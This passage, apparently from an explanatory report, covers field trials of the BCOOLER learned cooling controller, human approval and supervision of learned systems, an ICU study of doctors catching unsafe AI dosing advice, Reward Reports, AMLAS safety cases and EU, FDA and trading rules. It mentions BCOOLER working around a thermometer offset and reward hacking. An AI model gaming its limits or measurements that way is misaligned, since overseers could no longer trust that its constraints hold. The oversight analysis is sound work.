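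Even the improved model did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The engineers suspected that the old controller's fixed patterns had prevented the model from separating the pumps' effect from everything else. They therefore discarded that controller's records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own decisions, although they had about ten times as much of the older data. But new data came in at fewer than 300 records a day, and the building managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks.

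A hotel cooling project had the same problem years later. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from the records of a conventional controller, which opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot. For some units, the simulator associated open valves with hot rooms instead of predicting that opening a valve would cool the room. In another check, predicted energy use fell as the valve opened on 26 of 45 units, although the two rose together in the raw data. The team corrected the energy predictions by hand, and later dropped the simulator and trained the controller directly on the records. The controller has run silently on 104 units since September 2026, without operating the valves, so there are no measured savings yet.

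### The two live trials

Each BCOOLER trial lasted three months, during a change of season. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days, so in any two weeks each ran once on every day of the week. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the other controller might still be affecting the plant. They then compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

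BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building, following the order in which the paper introduces the sites. The rule-based controller had been tuned before the trials, so the savings over an average plant might be larger.

Part of the saving came from making the condenser water colder, whereas the old controller kept its temperature fixed. This took more power in the cooling towers but let the chillers run more efficiently. BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had spare capacity. Its savings also grew during the trial, which could have been due to more training data, software fixes or the cooler autumn weather. The trial can't separate these effects.

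The paper doesn't give a margin of error for either figure, and such margins can be wide. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test in an occupied house, where a learned controller used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. BCOOLER's trials were longer and had a better comparison, so the uncertainty in its figures is probably smaller.

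The trials avoided the common mistake of testing a controller in only some of a building's rooms. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) found that only 34 of 80 field studies in commercial buildings controlled a whole building. In its simulated example, a controller saved $1.83 on heating one quarter of a building, but heat leaking in from the other rooms added $1.21 to the cost of heating them, so the true saving was $0.62. BCOOLER controlled central plants, so its savings couldn't come from neighbouring rooms in this way. But its reward counted only the plant's energy, so it would not have included any extra electricity that fans used elsewhere in the building.

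BCOOLER violated the limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the rule-based controller. Both controllers stayed within the limits most of the time, and some violations occurred because the limits were too tight. The team took the similar rates as evidence that occupants were just as comfortable, which is reasonable if the limits represent comfort well but less direct than asking the occupants. In the house that Mulayim and colleagues tested, the occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller.

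### Conflicting limits and drifting sensors

Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. They and the engineers worked out the 59 rules for settings and 24 for measurements with Trane's help. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some of which changed over time.

Sometimes the rules contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no candidate actions. The engineers traced the rules responsible and worked with Trane to change them. They also compared the two controllers' decisions and found several cases where the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its rules had allowed it. The team relaxed those rules.

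The sensors and chillers also changed over time. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe should give nearly the same reading. At times they differed noticeably, and recalibration then made the readings jump. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly made the chillers less efficient until someone cleaned them. Daily retraining helped the model adapt, but only gradually, because it used all the data collected so far. After two months, each new day of data added less than 2% to the training set.

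BCOOLER could learn to work around some of these errors. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and still produced a reading of 45°F in the pipe. But if the pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one, the water would have been 47°F, above the limit, and BCOOLER could not have detected this.

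### Switching off and back on

The rule-based controller controlled the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building-management system turned on a switch. The building-management system then checked each recommendation and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned automatically to the old program if a limit was violated by more than the tolerated amount, or if BCOOLER produced no action because of a bug or conflicting rules. The engineers and Trane could also each switch BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, after which it could not resume control until Trane switched it back on.

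The automatic rules would detect a measurement outside its limits but not wasted energy. If BCOOLER had used 10% more power than the old controller while keeping every measurement in range, neither rule would have applied. Comparing the two controllers on alternating days would have revealed the waste, but an operator who stops alternating after a trial can no longer make that comparison.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar arrangement already in use at Google. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in, the cloud software and the local controls both checked the rest, and operators could take over at any time. An earlier version only made recommendations, but operators found that carrying them out took too much work. The newer system cut energy use by about 30% on average, measured against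 past performance, so the figure isn't comparable with BCOOLER's.

### How far the result extends

The trials tested the system as a whole, so nobody knows how much each safeguard contributed. To measure how many bad decisions the uncertainty penalty prevented, for example, the team would have had to run the system with and without it through a similar range of weather, and three months was too short for that.

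Cooling is also a favourable task for a learned value function because the team could compare a prediction with the result after 15 minutes, and a reliable older controller could always take over. Few medical decisions have either advantage. Besides rule-based control, another alternative to a learned controller is model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building's heat flow. Mulayim and colleagues tested it in the same house, where it saved 18.1%, almost as much as the learned controller, and kept the occupants comfortable.

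Two sites are too few to show how well the method would transfer to others. BCOOLER used the same basic algorithm at both, but the engineers still had to define the settings, limits and sensor readings for each one. They prepared the second site's data faster by using a checklist of faults from the first. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that members of the team built and checked against data from a large cooling system. The simulator could let engineers test changes without waiting for the right weather.

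Companies have since sold related products, but little public evidence shows how they work. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that Google had begun offering a similar service to cloud customers, and that former Google engineers had founded a company, Phaidra, to sell such controls to industry. ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites* reported that software from BrainBox AI, another developer, now owned by Trane, cut energy use by nearly 15% at three Amazon grocery warehouses. That figure comes from the companies themselves, and nothing published connects the software to BCOOLER's method.

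*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies included a trial in a real building. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues write in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) that most controllers still work well only in the building they were developed for. Their competition, whose organisers include people from Google, scores each controller on six simulated buildings in five climates, all of them new to the controller. Entries close in January 2027, and the organisers plan to try the best controllers at four real sites.

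## Human authority, documentation and rules

The right form of human authority over a learned system depends on how fast it acts, whether people can undo its mistakes and how soon they find out about them. BCOOLER made 288 decisions a day without anyone approving each one, but an operator could switch it off at any time. A system that advises doctors on sepsis makes far fewer decisions, and a doctor makes the final decision in each case.

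### Approving, supervising and auditing

Under *approval*, no action takes effect until a person accepts it. Under *supervision*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under *audit*, people set limits in advance, let the system act within them and review its records later. DiDi's dispatch system and a sepsis adviser call for different arrangements:

| | DiDi dispatch | Sepsis dosing |
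|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 2 seconds | About an hour |
| Can people undo a bad decision? | Mostly; a rider or driver loses some minutes | Often not |
| When is the outcome known? | By the end of the driver's day | After 90 days |
| Suitable arrangement | Audit | Approval |

DiDi runs 43,200 rounds of matching a day, so a person can't approve the matches or even watch them individually. But one poor match does little harm, and the company can review a day's results that evening. In sepsis treatment, a doctor has time to check each dose, while an audit of deaths would come months too late for the patients treated in the meantime.

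Human supervision suits a cooling plant, which responds within minutes and has an older controller ready to take over. A system that acts quickly and irreversibly leaves too little time for it. The humanoid robot, for example, could fall before a person could step in.

### Do doctors catch unsafe advice?

Human approval only helps if people reject bad recommendations and accept good ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. The simulation used a mannequin, a chart and a monitor, and a researcher played the nurse. The doctor then saw a recommendation, prescribed again and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose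 automatically.

The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, in the style of a reinforcement learning system. Four of the six were safe, and the other two were for extreme overdoses or underdoses.

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |

According to the paper's abstract, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have stopped it. Without that help, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have reached the patient.

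Doctors in the experiment also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the advice they saw was unsafe, which would be far too high a rate for a real system. If the rate were 1%, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 3% of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose, because unsafe recommendations would be so rare.

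Stopping safe advice isn't always a mistake, because "safe" here only meant that the dose wasn't extreme, and the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. But if a learned policy were better than usual practice, patients would lose the benefit each time a doctor wrongly rejected its advice.

Doctors also changed their own prescriptions after seeing the advice in 46% of trials. Festor and colleagues measured its influence as

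$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

A doctor who first chose 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. An extreme recommendation can therefore shift a prescription towards it even when the doctor would never let a machine give the full dose.

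Explanations didn't seem to help. One type described the gap in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, which looks just as convincing when the recommended dose's value is an overestimate. The 19 doctors whose eye movements the researchers could track glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more often at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor.

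The nurse tried once per session to persuade the doctor to change a decision about unsafe advice. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe dose.

Results might be worse on real wards. These doctors had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues say may have inflated the 83%. Doctors may also check a recommendation less carefully after accepting 200 sensible ones in a row than when two in six are bad. Some of the apparent misses, however, may have been disagreements about which doses were unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

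### More approval or firmer limits?

The main argument for human approval is that a person can catch a mistake nobody listed in advance, and may know things about the patient that the records lack. In the AI Clinician study, Festor and colleagues defined certain treatment choices as hazardous and examined which patients' doctors had made them. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so in patients with less organ failure and low lactate. They may have judged that these patients were well enough to tolerate it, and a fixed rule would have overridden their decision.

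The same analysis also supports automatic limits. Doctors who gave the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure tended to do so in patients with more severe organ failure. Festor and colleagues suggest that such patients may have needed the high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. An automatic limit would catch that mistake equally reliably at any hour, whatever colleagues argued. Requiring a doctor's approval is also a weak check on errors that doctors also make. Doctors left low blood pressure essentially untreated in more than half of the recorded cases, so many would presumably have approved a machine's advice to do the same.

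A doctor still needs a way to override a limit for an unusual patient. But if overriding takes one click, the limit soon depends on the judgment of the same tired doctor it was meant to back up. Requiring a second doctor's agreement would preserve more of the limit's protection.

Limits and approval work best together when they catch different errors. Suppose a system gives 100 unsafe recommendations, of which 70 are extreme doses and 30 are subtle mistakes. Doctors stop 83% of the extreme doses and, as a guess, 40% of the subtle mistakes. A dose limit blocks all of the extreme doses and none of the subtle mistakes.

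| Protection | Unsafe recommendations that get through |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 30 |
| Limit alone | 30 |
| Both | 18 |

The remaining 18 are all subtle. A hospital that already has dose limits needs to know how often its doctors catch ones like these, but the experiment offers little evidence about that, because it tested doctors on extreme doses that a limit could have blocked anyway.

### Writing down what the reward leaves out

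Someone who reviews a system's records needs to know what its designers were trying to achieve. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, which the system's team updates for as long as the system runs. The document has six parts: basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

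Its most useful feature is that it separates *performance metrics*, which are part of the reward or which designers use to tune the system, from *oversight metrics*, which are not part of the reward but must still be watched. The designers have to explain why they left each oversight metric out of the reward. They also list known cases of reward hacking in the field and describe how they built the reward, including how they scaled its terms.

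Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In *control feedback*, the system's observations determine its actions, as when the notification app detects that a user is rested and sends a message. In *behaviour feedback*, the resulting data shape a new policy, as when the app retrains on its own log. In *exogenous feedback*, the system changes the world around it, as when rival apps start sending more messages to compete. The reward rarely captures exogenous feedback, because the changes happen through people and companies outside the system's model.

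A short report on the notification app might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reward | Minutes of use after each decision, with a discount factor of 0.8 |
| Left out of the reward | Whether users were glad of those minutes; surveys take a month and reach few users |
| Known failure | Teasers raise use but users regret opening them |
| Feedback | The app retrains on evenings shaped by its own messages; rival apps may respond |
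| Review the system if | The users' surveyed return falls below 30, or predicted and received returns differ by more than 5 |
| Changelog | 3 March: teasers added. 10 April: users' return down from 33.3 to −16.7. 11 April: teasers removed |

Predicted and received returns still matched in April, so only the survey triggered the review. Without a changelog, an engineer who joined a year later might well add teasers again.

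The format includes a description of the form of any learned value function, but no separate entry for how far the function's predictions were from the returns. It also relies on designers to report their own blind spots, and a trigger does nothing unless somebody measures it and has the authority to act. In an example about Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues therefore ask who can veto its public operation and what outputs would make its designers take it offline.

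There is little sign that companies have adopted the format. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the BlenderBot 3 report themselves, in correspondence with its designers. They also wrote reports on MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. On the project's website, Reward Reports, they offer a template and advertise for interns but name no organisation that uses the format. Companies could keep such reports internally, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

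### From a hazard to evidence

A Reward Report describes a system but doesn't argue that it is safe. Engineers make that argument in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. AMLAS, the method behind the AI Clinician study, shows how to build one for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, designed it so that each piece of evidence traces back to a hazard in the whole system. It has six stages:

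1. Identify the hazards and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Translate those requirements into terms that its developers can build and test.
3. Set requirements for the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Have an independent team verify it.
6. Test it inside the complete system and log its errors.

If a requirement fails at any stage, the team goes back to an earlier one.

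*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. The original assumes that developers collect a dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent often generates its own data by acting in a simulator. The third stage of AMLAS-RL therefore produces three plans, for training, internal testing and verification, and developers do not see the verification plan while they work. Requirements apply to whole sequences of actions because a single action may look harmless on its own. The error log must also record sequences, and the development log must include the reward function.

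Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle whose policy learns from a critic. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The reward pays for getting closer to the goal and subtracts penalties for unsafe zones and collisions. The developers' tests and the independent checks gave these results:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
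|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every general test but failed when it started close to the obstacle, so the verifiers recommended going back to the third stage. A second team with its own plan found a weakness that did not show up in the average result of 1,000 random trials.

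The passing results are less certain than they look. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the tests compared it with an average. Many missions could have taken well over 20 steps even though the average was 15.9. The printed formulas for the formal check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results evidently reflect the intended meaning.

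AMLAS makes gaps in an argument easier to see, but it can't identify hazards that a team has missed. Hodge and colleagues stress that a safety case must stay valid for a system's whole operating life, so the system should keep checking the requirements as it runs and log any violation that would invalidate the case.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these practices for systems it classes as high-risk, but most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

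One reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

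Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, remain aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. For a sepsis adviser, stopping safely would mean returning to the doctor's own prescription. BCOOLER's switch, which returns control to the old controller, is the kind of arrangement the article describes.

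Inspecting a stop button is much easier than showing that people will press it at the right moment. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. The results from the simulated ward support that concern, since doctors didn't examine the on-screen explanation more closely when the advice was dangerous.

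A separate article covers robustness, which providers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into its later inputs. That would apply to a high-risk system that retrains on a log of its own choices. The article also calls for resistance to outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, as the adversary did with KataGo. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and difficulties in applying them.

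Providers of high-risk systems must follow a monitoring plan after sale. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, according to the law firm CMS. Incident reporting works for sudden, visible failures but less well for a dosing policy that raises mortality by a few percentage points, because no single death looks like an incident.

Many value-based systems fall outside these duties. The amended definition of a safety component, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. A cooling controller that only saves energy would normally be excluded, but not if its failure would endanger people. One of BCOOLER's buildings contained a clinic, so whether the exclusion would apply there might depend on what the clinic needed the cooling for.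 Even a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product or use that the Act lists.

The rules are also looser for older systems. A sepsis adviser that goes on sale in 2027 would stay exempt after August 2028 unless its design changed significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Walking robots and other machinery are no longer subject to the full high-risk regime, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

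### Medical updates and automated trading

A regulator that approves a fixed product has a problem when a value network is retrained regularly. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed makers of medical devices to seek approval for a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. In guidance issued in December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration called for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. After approval, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time.

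For a system that recommends sepsis treatment, such a plan might allow retraining every three months on new records, with the same inputs and the same reward. It could require the old version to stay in use if the new one made more hazardous choices or if its effective sample size fell below 500. A new reward would probably fall outside the plan, since it changes the system's objective.

Rules for automated trading rely more on hard limits, as one would expect where decisions are fast and hard to reverse. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be errors. The EU's 2017 technical standards for algorithmic trading also required a kill function to cancel unexecuted orders and a system that issues alerts within five seconds of a problem. Such limits would stop a trading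 agent from making a huge purchase, however much its Q-value overstated the return. But the same agent could lose money on thousands of small trades without reaching a limit.

None of these rules mentions value functions or overestimation. Annex IV of the AI Act covers the reward in general terms, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to document what they designed the system to optimise. But neither the Act nor the American rules specifically require providers to compare predicted returns with the returns received, or to show that a higher reward goes with better outcomes for people. A regulator could ask for both under the Act's broader duties on accuracy and monitoring. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which could include both checks.
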